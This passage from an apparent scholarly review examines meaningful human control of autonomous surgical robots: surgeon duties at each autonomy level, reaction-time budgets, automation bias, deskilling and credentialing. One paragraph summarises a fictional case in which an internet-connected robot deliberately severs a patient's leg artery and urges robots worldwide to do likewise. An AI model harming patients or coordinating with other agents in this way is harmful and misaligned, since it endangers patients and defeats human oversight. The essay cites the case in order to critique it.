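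Calvert says little about surgical robots and relies mainly on Ficuciello and colleagues. Calvert finds that nobody has yet developed an explicit framework for applying meaningful human control in healthcare, because a human controller is always clearly in charge. That description reasonably fits a surgeon at a da Vinci console, but it is much less convincing for a robot that corrects its own stitches. In that case the surgeon is nominally in charge, and the assessor has to determine whether she actually is.

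The framework's only medical example is software that diagnoses disease. Calvert recommends stating whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible, requiring a physician to approve each diagnosis before treatment, and alerting the physician when the software has low confidence. The advice on responsibility applies equally well to surgery. The advice on approval is harder to transfer, because a robot with its needle in the bowel wall cannot wait for long, as diagnostic software usually can.

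Calvert built the framework from published work, with advice from six experts on which related concepts to include, and did not test it on a working device. The framework helps an assessor list who can influence a robot. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because someone has to define the relevant human reasons for each system and check that the system responds to them.

### Tracking in the bowel-suturing case

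Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected their conditions to apply outside the military, since healthcare can affect people's lives as much as war does. The reasons a system must track depend on its setting. A healthcare robot does not need to follow the laws of war, but it should respond more readily to a person's distress than a shop robot should.

In bowel surgery, an important reason not to place a stitch somewhere is that the tissue has a poor blood supply and may not heal. To track this reason, the robot and its supervisor together would have to meet two conditions:

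1. if the blood supply at the next stitch were poor, the stitch would move or the sewing would stop
2. if the blood supply were good, the sewing would not stop for that reason.

Suppose that the robot, like STAR, follows fluorescent markers in the bowel. When the tissue shifts, the markers shift with it and the robot moves the stitch. But the markers indicate only where the tissue is. The robot would sew dying tissue as neatly as healthy tissue, so on its own it fails the first condition. Even a hundred perfect joins in healthy bowel would not reveal this problem, so researchers would have to test the robot on bowel with a reduced blood supply.

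The surgeon can make up for what the robot cannot sense, but only if she has a clear view and enough time to respond. For example, she and the robot together track the blood supply if she sees the tissue darken and has time to stop the robot, but not if an instrument blocks her view or the next stitch comes too soon.

A hospital or manufacturer can also improve tracking without making the robot more capable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars their own lanes to keep them away from cyclists they cannot handle. Similarly, a hospital could use the robot only after a separate test has shown a good blood supply at both ends of the bowel, or the manufacturer could make the robot stop and request approval before any correction larger than one millimetre.

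*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports an objection to how researchers have implemented tracking. Critics say that researchers have treated the reasons a system tracks as mental states, such as a person's intentions, when the reasons that matter for responsibility are facts. In the bowel-suturing case, the surgeon might wrongly believe that the tissue is healthy and intend the robot to sew it. A robot that followed her intention would ignore the fact that the tissue is unhealthy, which is a reason not to sew it. The critics add that a fact is a reason for everybody, so a robot's response to it cannot show which person is responsible.

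The objection is a good reason to test whether a robot responds to facts about the tissue as well as to the surgeon's wishes. It is a weaker objection to the criterion as a whole, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to both and rely on tracing to identify a responsible person.

### Tracing in the bowel-suturing case

Taken literally, the tracing condition requires only one person who understands the robot and accepts responsibility for it. An engineer at the manufacturer could therefore satisfy it even if the surgeon completely misunderstood the robot. This is too weak for surgery because the engineer has not seen the patient's anatomy. An assessor should require someone in the operating room, normally the supervising surgeon, to meet the condition.

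The surgeon has to acquire that understanding before the operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and then cannot prevent a crash, he may still be responsible for it. Similarly, a surgeon who never asked whether the robot senses blood supply may be responsible for a leak, even if she could not have prevented it once suturing had begun.

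Designers have to make such checks feasible. If the manufacturer's instructions don't cover blood supply and the screen shows a reassuring green line around the tissue, the surgeon's mistake may trace back to the manufacturer.

Small changes in the case alter the result:

| Situation | Do surgeon and robot together track blood supply? | Does the surgeon meet the tracing condition? |
|---|---|---|
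| The robot follows markers only. The surgeon knows this, sees the tissue clearly and has time to stop the robot. | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but an instrument hides the tissue. | No | Yes |
| The robot follows markers only. The surgeon thinks the green line means healthy tissue, so she does not check. | No | No |
| The robot measures blood flow and stops when it is low. The surgeon wrongly thinks that it also limits the tension on the thread. | Yes | No |

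The last situation is the easiest to overlook because the robot handles blood supply well, so the surgeon has good reason to trust it. Nobody in the room is watching for a stitch that is too tight.

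## Setting the surgeon's duties at each level of autonomy

A surgeon needs to know what her robot can and cannot sense, and what to do about it. Ficuciello and colleagues set out her duties for autonomy Levels 0 to 3. She moves the instrument at Level 0, overrides the robot's corrections at Level 1, supervises a task at Level 2 and judges a plan at Level 3.

They treat the phrase "in control to a significant extent" as a requirement built into the scale, but Yang and colleagues were describing robots that essentially did what the physician commanded and settled some of the details themselves. That description could stop being true as robots change, so the surgeon's duties need their own justification. Amoroso and Tamburrini base them on beneficence and non-maleficence, which makes the duties hard to defend whenever carrying them out would leave the patient worse off.

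### What the surgeon has to do at Levels 0 to 3

At Level 0, the robot's design gives the surgeon control, and she only has to check that the instrument moves as she intended. This is harder in microsurgery, because she may intend a movement her own hand could not make.

At Level 1, a virtual fixture may resist a movement that the surgeon intends. Ficuciello and colleagues conclude that she must be able to override the robot's corrections and have enough time and information to decide whether to do so.

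*Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes a guide of this kind for an operation on newborns with an abnormal connection between the windpipe and the gullet. The software limits how the instruments can move while the surgeon loops the thread for a stitch. Surgeons found the work less physically demanding and finished it sooner. But if the tissue tore and the loop had to go somewhere else, the surgeon would have to recognise that the guide was now wrong and disengage the guide.

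At Level 2, the surgeon takes her hands off the controls, watches the robot carry out the task, and overrides it promptly if necessary. How often she has to look depends on how quickly something can go wrong. Suppose a misplaced stitch becomes visible 4 seconds before the needle enters the tissue, and she needs 1 second to stop the robot. She has to look at least every 3 seconds to be sure of stopping it in time. If she looks every 10 seconds, she will catch only about 3 in 10 such mistakes.

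At Level 3, the surgeon has to decide competently whether to approve a plan. Ficuciello and colleagues say this means understanding why the robot proposes the plan, weighing it against the alternatives, and deciding in time. If the robot offers only one plan, she has to compare it with how she would have done the operation herself.

They suggest that future robots may need to explain their plans. Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing about judges who use artificial intelligence, distinguish two things a person might need:

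- **Interpretability:** information about how the machine processes its data, in a form people can understand.
- **Explainability:** an account of the reasons for what the machine has done or proposes to do.

A bowel-suturing robot might explain its plan by showing which points on the tissue it used to plan the join and by indicating that it moved a stitch to avoid a fold. Ficuciello and colleagues do not specify what kind of explanation surgeons need. A reasonable minimum is an explanation that lets the surgeon say what would make her reject the plan.

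Sources disagree about how closely a surgeon must watch a Level 3 robot after approving its plan. Yang and colleagues write that the robot can work "without close oversight", and *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* describes STAR as needing human approval only for its plan. Ficuciello and colleagues, however, describe Level 3 as autonomy under human supervision. Ficuciello and colleagues are right about bowel surgery, because the tissue may move after the surgeon approves a plan based on its current position. A surgeon using a Level 3 robot therefore has the Level 2 duties as well.

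They set no duties for Levels 4 and 5, which they considered too far off to do more than speculate about. They also doubted the argument that fully autonomous robots could bring good surgery to remote areas, since the robots might be so expensive that they would help only wealthy patients and people with no surgeon at all, such as astronauts. Since then, experimental robots have carried out sequences of surgical steps on pig tissue, so the lack of duties for Level 4 is becoming a practical problem.

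### What the robot does, where and how

Two robots at the same level of autonomy can require very different amounts of vigilance from the surgeon. Ficuciello and colleagues therefore adjust the surgeon's duties according to what the robot does by itself, where in the body it works, and how it does the work, including whether it learned the task from data. Their main example contrasts ROBODOC with STAR, both of which they put at Level 2.

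| | Bone milling with ROBODOC | Bowel suturing with STAR |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | Cuts a cavity to a plan | Places stitches and adjusts their positions |
| Where it works | In rigid bone | In soft tissue that moves and changes shape |
| How it works | Follows a path computed beforehand | Tracks the tissue and updates the plan as it sews |
| What the surgeon has to judge | Whether the cutting still matches the plan | Whether the tissue has moved, and whether the robot has responded correctly |

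*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, attributes most of the difficulty of automating surgery to the anatomy, which it compares to the road a self-driving car has to handle. Anatomy varies between patients and shifts with each breath, and the bowel also moves as it pushes its contents along. Different organs can have similar textures, so they may be hard to tell apart on camera.

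The surgeon supervising STAR also has to judge how the robot responds to these changes. According to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, STAR placed about 66% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt in later tests on live animals, and hesitated an average of 0.34 times per stitch. At that rate, the surgeon would have to decide about seven times in a join of 20 stitches whether the robot was making a routine correction or having difficulty.

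A robot can need retries and still produce good final results. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports an experiment on four pigs in which STAR was more consistent than expert surgeons in the spacing of its stitches and the amount of tissue it took with each one. According to the review, such robots still need automatic real-time safeguards before they operate on patients.

Even at Level 1, the surgeon's duties depend on how the robot learned its task. A surgeon who draws the boundary of a virtual fixture herself knows what it protects, but a boundary drawn by software that learned from examples is an uncertain statistical estimate. Ficuciello and colleagues say that she has to check such a boundary more often or more carefully. The same applies to the bowel-suturing system in *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, which uses neural networks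 to find where the join should start and end. An error in either position could affect the whole row of stitches, so the surgeon should check both before she approves the plan.

Surgeons may find it harder to judge the plans that robots learn to make. When Ficuciello and colleagues wrote, robots learned surgical strategies from plans made by people, so an experienced surgeon had a good chance of recognising the reasoning. They expect that robots may eventually learn from plans made by robots and the results of the operations that used them. A plan could then look wrong to the surgeon either because it is a mistake or because it is better than anything she has seen.

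Amoroso and Tamburrini apply the same three distinctions to weapons, but they also set a strict default for weapons and require its opponents to argue for exceptions. The surgical scheme has no default, so it can establish that STAR needs closer supervision than ROBODOC, but not how much supervision either robot needs.

### When the robot is supposed to help less expert surgeons

The first conflict with beneficence arises because the less experienced surgeons who would gain most from a microsurgery robot may lack the expertise to supervise it.

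Ficuciello and colleagues describe an operation in which surgeons might want such help. In transanal endoscopic microsurgery, a surgeon removes a tumour from the rectum through the anus, with very little room to work. Closing the wound is the hardest part, and even trained surgeons often prefer to leave it open. A small but significant number of patients then develop abscesses in the pelvis, and some are in severe pain or at risk of sepsis.

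Suppose a robot could close this wound but stopped after three stitches. A surgeon who could not finish the job might take the stitches out and leave the wound open, as many surgeons do now. But if a robot stopped halfway through joining the artery of a severed finger, somebody would have to finish the join or the finger could die. The conflict is therefore much more serious when the work cannot safely be left unfinished.

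It also matters which skill the supervisor lacks, because she might learn to recognise a bad stitch much sooner than she learns to sew a good one. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that even non-experts benefit when software steers an instrument through the body or manages the camera view. This is only somewhat encouraging, because non-experts can benefit from software without being able to catch its mistakes, and a bad camera view is easier to notice than a stitch that is slightly too deep.

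A hospital could reduce the conflict by having a less experienced surgeon supervise the robot while an expert stays close enough to take over in time. Each expert could then help more patients than she could operate on herself, though a hospital with no expert still could not offer the operation safely. Yang and colleagues warn that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills may decline as robots do more of the work, which may also leave fewer experts.

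### When there is no time for approval

The second conflict arises in emergencies. At Level 3, the surgeon has to understand and compare plans before approving one, and a patient who is bleeding heavily may die in that time.

A simple calculation shows when approval is worth the delay. Let b be the share of the robot's plans that would kill the patient, c the share of those that the surgeon would catch, r the rise in the risk of death for each minute of delay, and t the number of minutes she needs. If she never rejects a good plan and can always replace a bad one safely, asking for her approval saves lives when

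b × c > r × t

Suppose that 2% of the robot's plans would be fatal and the surgeon would catch half of them. Her approval then prevents 1 death in 100 operations. If each minute of delay raises the risk of death by one percentage point, approval is worthwhile when it takes 30 seconds but causes more deaths than it prevents when it takes 2 minutes. These numbers are invented, but an emergency alone doesn't justify skipping approval, because the result also depends on how often the robot is wrong and how good the surgeon is at noticing.

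Ficuciello and colleagues consider two remedies, both of which avoid this delay. The robot could start by default unless the surgeon vetoes its plan, or it could have restricted unconditional autonomy, which would let it carry out a limited task without needing her approval.

They place this new level between Levels 3 and 4, which is slightly odd. They describe a Level 4 robot as performing a whole procedure under human supervision. At the new level, the robot performs less of the operation but the surgeon also has less control, so the level is below Level 4 in one respect and above it in another. It would be clearer to state separately how much of the operation the robot performs and how the surgeon can intervene.

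### Testing the argument for restricted unconditional autonomy

The argument is that a robot that plans and acts faster than a person should not have to wait for one. Speed is a good reason to let the robot start without the surgeon's approval, but a much weaker reason to stop her from interrupting it, because her watching does not slow a robot that has already started.

Justifying the removal of the surgeon's power to stop the robot also requires showing that her mistaken stops would do more harm than her correct stops would do good. This could be true. For example, an alarming image might lead her to interrupt the robot halfway through sealing an artery, when stopping was the most dangerous thing she could do. But showing this would require evidence about how surgeons and robots work together, which a test of the robot's speed does not provide.

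Ficuciello and colleagues describe leaving surgeons "without any gating power". This clearly means that the surgeon doesn't approve the plan beforehand, but less clearly that the surgeon has no emergency stop. Anyone proposing a robot that works this way should say whether the surgeon could still stop it in an emergency.

Defence against incoming missiles, like a surgical emergency, leaves no time to approve each action, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still want a person to be able to abort the system's attacks. The comparison supports letting a surgical robot start by itself in an emergency, but not taking away the surgeon's stop button.

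If the robot's software switches this mode on when it detects an emergency, a false alarm could exclude the surgeon from an operation in which she had plenty of time to act. She could instead switch it on herself, which would take about a second and leave her to decide whether the situation justified it.

Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that comparing human and robot performance might one day justify this kind of autonomy. They also point out that some future robots may do things no surgeon can, leaving no human performance to compare them with. Researchers could then compare patients' results with those of the best existing treatment.

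The argument therefore justifies a narrow exception. The robot may start a limited task without approval if researchers have tested that task in real conditions and waiting would probably lead to more deaths than approval prevents. The surgeon should still be able to stop the robot unless there is good evidence that doing so harms patients. Much of the responsibility moves to the people who decide beforehand which emergencies qualify.

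The 2024 chapter by Ficuciello and colleagues keeps the level-by-level duties and the distinctions between what, where and how, but gives emergencies more prominence. In 2019, they raised emergencies near the end of the article, among "more speculative questions". The chapter's abstract lists emergency surgery beside microsurgery as a reason to extend autonomy beyond what robots can do now. The chapter's wording is also more cautious. In the introduction to the 2019 article, Ficuciello and colleagues wrote that surgeons might have to give up meaningful human control in some emergencies, while the chapter's abstract refers to "possible tensions" between control and beneficence.

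The chapter appeared in a handbook whose editors also warn against overrating human control. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) argue that relaxing control need not cause malfunctions or responsibility gaps, and that more independent machines can sometimes be safer.

### HOT-Bot and the case against full autonomy

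Jones and Bramstedt (2026) take a stricter view in *The Bot is Up!* and want to keep robots from operating with full autonomy for now. Their reason is the precautionary principle, that people should act in advance to prevent harm. Jones is a children's surgeon and a paid ethics adviser to the drug company Roche, where Bramstedt is head of bioethics.

Their framework, HOT-Bot, has three parts:

- **Humane:** developers should make robots safe, secure, fair and beneficial to patients.
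- **Oversight:** the surgeon must be able to control, override or stop the robot at all times, and the product's label must state that it needs a human in the loop.
- **Transparency:** manufacturers should disclose what the artificial intelligence does and where its limits are, so that surgeons can tell their patients.

The second part would forbid any version of restricted unconditional autonomy that took away the surgeon's stop button. It would probably allow a robot to start by default in an emergency, as long as the surgeon could still intervene.

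Jones and Bramstedt support their proposal with two fictional cases. In the first, a highly autonomous robot operates without the surgeon's supervision and misses a treatable cancer next to the surgical site. The patient returns six months later with a much larger tumour. In the second, a fully autonomous robot connected to the internet deliberately cuts the main artery and vein to a patient's leg during a hernia repair and encourages other robots around the world to do the same, putting more than 50,000 patients at risk.

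Neither case is strong evidence. Surgeons also miss tumours, so the first case would count against autonomous robots only if the robots missed more than surgeons do, or if a supervising surgeon would have caught what the robot missed. In the second case, a surgeon with a stop button might react only after the robot had cut the artery. Preventing robots from sending each other instructions during operations would be a more reliable protection.

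Robots running the same software can make the same mistake in many hospitals on the same day, whereas surgeons' mistakes are less likely to coincide. A surgeon beside each patient provides a check that does not depend on that software, which is a reason to keep her there even if the robot performs better on average.

The precautionary principle is less helpful when waiting and acting are both dangerous. If a patient is bleeding to death, waiting for the surgeon to approve the robot's plan could be the greater risk. The principle is a reason for caution about removing her power to stop the robot, but it isn't enough to justify always requiring her approval first.

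Jones and Bramstedt imagine a robot that detects an unexpected tumour but has no clear basis for choosing whether to remove it, ignore it, alert the surgeon, or stop altogether. In the most practical part of their proposal, they want developers to have the robot tell the surgeon when it is uncertain, so that she can decide what to do. But such alerts can only supplement her own checks, because software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

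They also hold that the surgeon remains ultimately accountable for the operation. This is fair only if she is in control by some independent standard, rather than merely labelled as being in the loop. Abbink and colleagues observe that, in law, nobody can simply declare a person to be in control in order to hold her accountable.

### The surgeon's duties in the bowel-suturing case

The robot in this case is at Level 3, so the surgeon has to judge its plan and supervise its work. A planned bowel join is rarely too urgent for her to spend a few minutes examining the plan, so the emergency exception doesn't apply.

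Before the robot starts, she should:

1. Decide whether this patient's bowel is similar enough to the tissue on which researchers have tested the robot.
2. Find out what the robot cannot sense, such as blood supply or thread tension, and plan how to check it herself.
3. Make sure that she or a colleague within reach can finish the join by hand.
4. Check that the stop control works and that she can see the tissue clearly.

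When she reviews the plan, she should:

5. Check where the join starts and ends, how far apart the stitches are, and whether the tissue looks healthy at each position.
6. Compare the plan with how she would have sewn the join, and reject it if she cannot explain an important difference.
7. Confirm the largest correction that the robot can make without asking her again.

While the robot sews, she should:

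8. Keep the needle and the site of the next stitch in view, and stop the robot if something hides them.
9. Judge each correction and watch for repeated attempts at the same stitch.
10. Watch for darkening tissue and overtight stitches if the robot cannot detect them.
11. Respond to the robot's warnings, but also stop it when her own judgement differs and the disagreement could matter to the patient.

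If she stops it, she should:

12. Make the needle and tissue safe, then inspect the stitches already in place.
13. Approve a new plan before the robot continues, or finish the join by hand.

The eleventh duty is difficult because people can come to trust a machine over their own judgement. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that non-maleficence requires hospitals to train surgeons to resist this bias.

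Other duties depend on how the manufacturer designs the robot. If the robot displays a correction only half a second before making it, the surgeon cannot reasonably have a duty to judge that correction. The manufacturer would have to slow the robot down, limit it to corrections too small to matter, or make it wait for the surgeon's approval.

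## Testing whether the surgeon can exercise control

A hospital's protocol can include all thirteen duties even if the surgeon cannot carry them out. An assessor can test whether she can by timing her and deliberately making the robot malfunction.

### A time budget

Suppose the needle of the bowel-suturing robot starts to drift off course at 5 mm/s and can travel 3 mm before it damages something. The surgeon has 0.6 seconds to respond, which is the distance divided by the speed (3 mm ÷ 5 mm/s).

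Suppose also that she needs 0.8 seconds to notice the drift, 0.5 seconds to decide that it is a fault and not a routine correction, and 0.4 seconds to press the pedal and bring the arm to a halt. That makes 1.7 seconds, by which time the needle has travelled 8.5 mm. She was watching and the pedal worked, but her control was nominal. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

| Speed of drift | Time available | Time needed | Distance travelled before the needle stops |
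|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/s | 0.6 s | 1.7 s | 8.5 mm: too late |
| 2 mm/s | 1.5 s | 1.7 s | 3.4 mm: slightly too late |
| 1 mm/s | 3 s | 1.7 s | 1.7 mm: in time |

The fastest drift she could stop within the margin is 3 mm ÷ 1.7 s, or about 1.8 mm/s. If 1.7 seconds is her average, this limit is too high, because she will often be slower. A safer calculation would use a time she meets in, say, 99 out of 100 trials.

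Equipment delays also add to the time needed. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* tested 35 people, from medical students to senior surgeons, with delays of up to 300 milliseconds between surgeon and robot. A 300-millisecond delay would raise the time needed in this example from 1.7 to 2 seconds. At 5 mm/s, that delay alone would use up half of the 3 mm margin.

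The budget becomes useful once measured times replace the assumed ones. The conditions of measurement matter because a surgeon who knows that a fault is coming will probably react faster than one who has just watched forty uneventful stitches. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports that, over 20 trials, the operator of an industrial bolt-tightening robot needed 3 to 10 seconds to get from stopping the robot to controlling it effectively by hand. A surgeon might be quicker or slower. But if bleeding continues after the robot stops, the budget has to cover taking over as well as stopping, and 3 seconds may not be enough.

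### Recognising a mistake

A surgeon who has time to intervene must also be able to see that something is wrong. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that developers have put a great deal of effort into what surgical robots can do and comparatively little into how surgeons can check them. They use "human-centered assurance" to mean the methods and interfaces that let a surgeon monitor a robot, verify its work and intervene.

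Much of the experimental work concerns one check, on the accuracy of registration. Before a robot can drill into a spine, its software has to register the surgeon's planning scan, which means matching it to the patient's position on the table. If the match is off by 3 mm, the hole will be off by about 3 mm, even if the plan is excellent and the arm moves perfectly. Current robots typically go ahead without independently verifying the match, so an error reaches the patient unless somebody catches it. Cho and colleagues cite one attempt to automate the check, which failed in over 6% of cases even in the narrow application its developers designed it for.

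People have not reliably judged whether the software's alignment is acceptable either. In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) showed 22 participants 12 X-ray images of the pelvis, with an outline of where the software had placed the bones. One display showed only the outline, another circled areas that might not match, and a third drew arrows from the outline to features that might fit better. Participants did better than chance with all three. But when the researchers applied one fixed limit for acceptable error, participants using the best display judged correctly only 65.1% of the time. Choosing a separate limit for each display raised the best result to 70.4%.

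Where people look may predict how well they judge. In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath tracked the eyes of people doing this task with the same three displays. Those who looked at mismatched areas more often and for longer made smaller errors, but how widely their gaze wandered was not clearly related to their errors. The eye tracker failed for 12 of the 22 participants, so the finding rests on ten people. It also doesn't show that telling people to look longer would help.

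These results may be due to nothing being at stake. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Feeling the Stakes* with 21 volunteers from a university, of whom they analyzed 18. After training in an office, half of the 18 judged six alignments of a vertebra there, and the other half did so in a mock operating room, where a robot arm imitated inserting a needle whenever a volunteer accepted an alignment.

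The volunteers in the mock operating room clicked on the images about twice as often as those in the office (11 times against 5.5), felt that their decisions had more impact, and reported a bigger rise in workload. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 70% in the office, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With nine people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but it does not support the idea that people would check reliably if they took the job seriously.

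The participants in these experiments were not practising surgeons working in their own specialty, and surgeons might recognise a misplaced bone more readily. However, the participants judged still images, and a moving needle would leave much less time for judgement.

Some checks are also far easier than others. *Accuracy of 3D volumetric image registration based on CT, MR and PET/CT* reports a test in which eight clinical observers looked at two differently coloured copies of a CT image laid over each other. Misalignment made the colour uneven. All eight spotted a shift of 0.16 mm every time, and they spotted a shift half that size about 80% of the time. Matching a scan to an exact copy of itself is much easier than matching it to a flat X-ray of a patient, but an assessor who finds that surgeons miss errors should still check whether the display is at fault before blaming the surgeons.

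### When software gives a second opinion

Having software check the alignment too could help, but it risks automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, trained software to accept or reject alignments of the pelvis, with 2 mm as the limit for an acceptable error. Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged alignments in several conditions. In one of them, the software also explained itself, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced its decision and an indication of whether it was certain. The researchers weighted the results to reflect how often the software was right and wrong in its full set of tests:

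| Who judged the alignment | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 54.7% |
| Person with the software's verdict | 71% |
| Person with the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| Software alone | 76% |

The participants did well when the software was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. Explanations increased their trust and helped a little with some kinds of error, but did not improve their overall accuracy. In both conditions, the person and the software together did worse than the software alone.

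Five people are too few to establish the size of these differences. The percentages also don't distinguish between types of error, which matter more to a patient than the overall score. About 72% of the alignments in the full set were bad, so a person who rejected every one without looking would have scored 72%, slightly better than the participants who had the software's help, but no operation could ever begin. An assessor therefore needs to know both how many bad alignments the checker accepts and how many good ones it rejects. The software scored 76% overall, but it looks worse on the first measure because it accepted about a quarter of the bad alignments.

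A simple formula shows when a human checker makes such a system more accurate. Let e be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, c the share of those errors that the person catches, and f the share of correct results that she wrongly overrules. She improves accuracy when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the surgeon wrongly overrules 5% of the machine's correct results. If the machine is wrong in 24% of cases, as this software was, she only has to catch more than about 16% of its errors to improve overall accuracy. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, she makes the results less accurate even if she catches every error, because she removes 2 mistakes in 100 cases and adds almost 5. As the machine becomes more accurate, she has to overrule fewer of its correct results to improve on it.

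However, having a surgeon check stitching plans may be worthwhile even if it makes the verdicts less accurate. Rejecting a sound plan may add a few minutes to the operation, but approving a bad one may cause a leak, so a surgeon who rejects too many plans could still make the operation safer.

People and machines can also do better together than either does alone. In their mini-review, Cho and colleagues describe a system for drilling screw holes in the spine that outperformed both full human control and full robot control. It combined a visual overlay, forces the surgeon could feel, and a model of where she was looking.

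Whether automation helps may depend on how senior the surgeon is. *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* describes a test in which three residents and seven specialists used a da Vinci to build a replacement bladder from tissue outside the body, once with a camera they moved themselves and once with one that moved automatically. The average times were almost the same, at 34 and 33 minutes, but they hid a difference between the groups. With the automatic camera, the residents and the less senior specialists were just under two minutes faster, while the most senior surgeons were 2 minutes and 44 seconds slower. The groups were tiny, however, and a slower operation is not necessarily worse.

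### Taking over

A surgeon may recognise an error and do nothing about it. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) reports pilot experiments in which human operators supervised a machine that held conversations with people. The operators could take over whenever they felt a conversation was breaking down, but nearly half never did, and users rated the supervised system no better than one with no supervisor. The researchers suspected that the operators had too little time to get used to the system, and that some could not tell when to step in.

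A surgeon watching a needle has stronger reasons to intervene than someone listening to a dull conversation. She may also have stronger reasons to hesitate, since stopping a needle halfway through the bowel wall carries its own risk. "Take over if necessary" is a poor instruction in both settings. A rule such as "stop if you cannot see the needle" would be easier to follow and test.

*The robotic PIANO* contrasts calm suturing with sudden heavy bleeding during ordinary console surgery. One surgeon may control the camera, both needle drivers and a third arm well while suturing calmly. When heavy bleeding hides the field, she may fixate on one part of the picture, lose track of which mode the system is in, or keep tasks that she should pass to colleagues at the bedside. Success in one phase of an operation is therefore weak evidence of success in another, so an assessor should test takeover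 in the phase where the surgeon is most likely to need it.

After taking over, the surgeon has to do the work herself, but the better the robot is, the less practice she gets. If she performs 50 bowel joins a year with a robot and has to take over in 2% of them, she will finish one a year by hand, probably a difficult one.

Colonoscopy provides some early evidence that skills can fade. Software that points out growths helps doctors find more of them, but Manfredi and colleagues report increasing evidence that it may also change how doctors behave and where they look. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the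 centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards.

The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. It also measured skill in noticing growths, and skill in sewing may fade faster, slower or not at all. But noticing is the skill a supervising surgeon depends on. Hospitals could track it by occasionally testing surgeons with the robot's aids turned off.

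### Training and credentialing

Before a surgeon may use a robot independently, a hospital normally has to credential her, which means confirming that she is competent to do so. *Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?* (Huffman et al., 2021) reviewed the policies of 42 US hospitals. For initial credentialing, the policies required an average of 3.24 cases observed by an experienced colleague.

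Three cases may be enough for the colleague to notice a surgeon who is plainly unready, but they give very little evidence of whether she can handle a rare failure. If a robot makes a serious error in one operation out of 50, the chance that she meets at least one such error in three cases is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. Even if the requirement were 20 cases, there would be a two-in-three chance that she never saw one. Simulated failures would give her that experience much more quickly.

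It is less clear how well simulated training carries over to patients. *The robotic PIANO* cites a systematic review of 17 studies of basic robotic training, with 484 participants in total. The studies measured what participants learned, but none measured their later behavior at work or their patients' outcomes. In a separate meta-analysis of seven trials, the estimates for skill and speed were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

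The usual assessments also concentrate on operating. One curriculum, the Competency-Based Assessment of Robotic Surgery Skills, has ten parts, including dissection, suturing, stapling and camera handling. These are the right skills for a surgeon at a console, but a surgeon supervising a Level 3 robot could excel at all of them and still approve a bad plan. A hospital would therefore need to test supervision as well.

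Software could help with the grading, but it needs testing on each new task. *The robotic PIANO* describes a system that analysed surgeons' movements with 97.1% accuracy on the tasks it was developed for, but with between 61% and 95% accuracy on other tasks.

A surgeon can also be close to her limit even when her patients do well. The same review cites a study of 72 robotic bowel operations by ten surgeons. Junior surgeons, who had a senior colleague directly supervising them, reported a higher mental workload and more difficulty keeping track of the situation than certified surgeons did, but short-term outcomes were comparable. A hospital that looked only at complications would have missed these differences and might not have known how much the outcomes depended on the senior colleague.

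### Reports of harm from robots in use

Laboratory experiments can show what surgeons miss, while adverse-event reports, which manufacturers, hospitals and others send to the FDA, describe what has gone wrong in practice.

*Adverse events in robotic surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. In about one event in ten, the team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, switch to another technique or postpone the surgery. Switching was the most common, at 7.3% of all events. A test of takeover therefore examines something surgeons have to do in real operations.

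These figures don't measure how often robots fail, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. They also don't show whether robotic surgery is more dangerous than ordinary surgery, which would require comparing similar patients who had the same operation. A rising number of reports may mean that robots are getting worse, that surgeons are using them more, or that hospitals are reporting more diligently. Twenty reports from 10,000 operations suggest a lower rate of events than 10 reports from 1,000, but only if staff were equally likely to report events in both cases.

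Most of the robots in these reports were teleoperated, so the reports contain little about supervising a robot that works by itself. Reports of harm also omit near misses, in which a surgeon stopped the robot just in time, though these would be the best evidence that a surgeon's supervision works.

The same problems affect reports about software that guides a surgeon's instruments. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, warns that registration failures can lead directly to surgical errors. It adds that regulators have no standard way to measure how well these systems perform registration. If a report describes an instrument in the wrong place, investigators may not be able to tell whether the software was wrong, the surgeon misread it, or the tissue had moved.

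A recording would help an investigator work out the time budget for a real accident. It should contain what the screen showed, when the error first became visible, when the surgeon reacted and how long the robot took to stop.

### Planting errors

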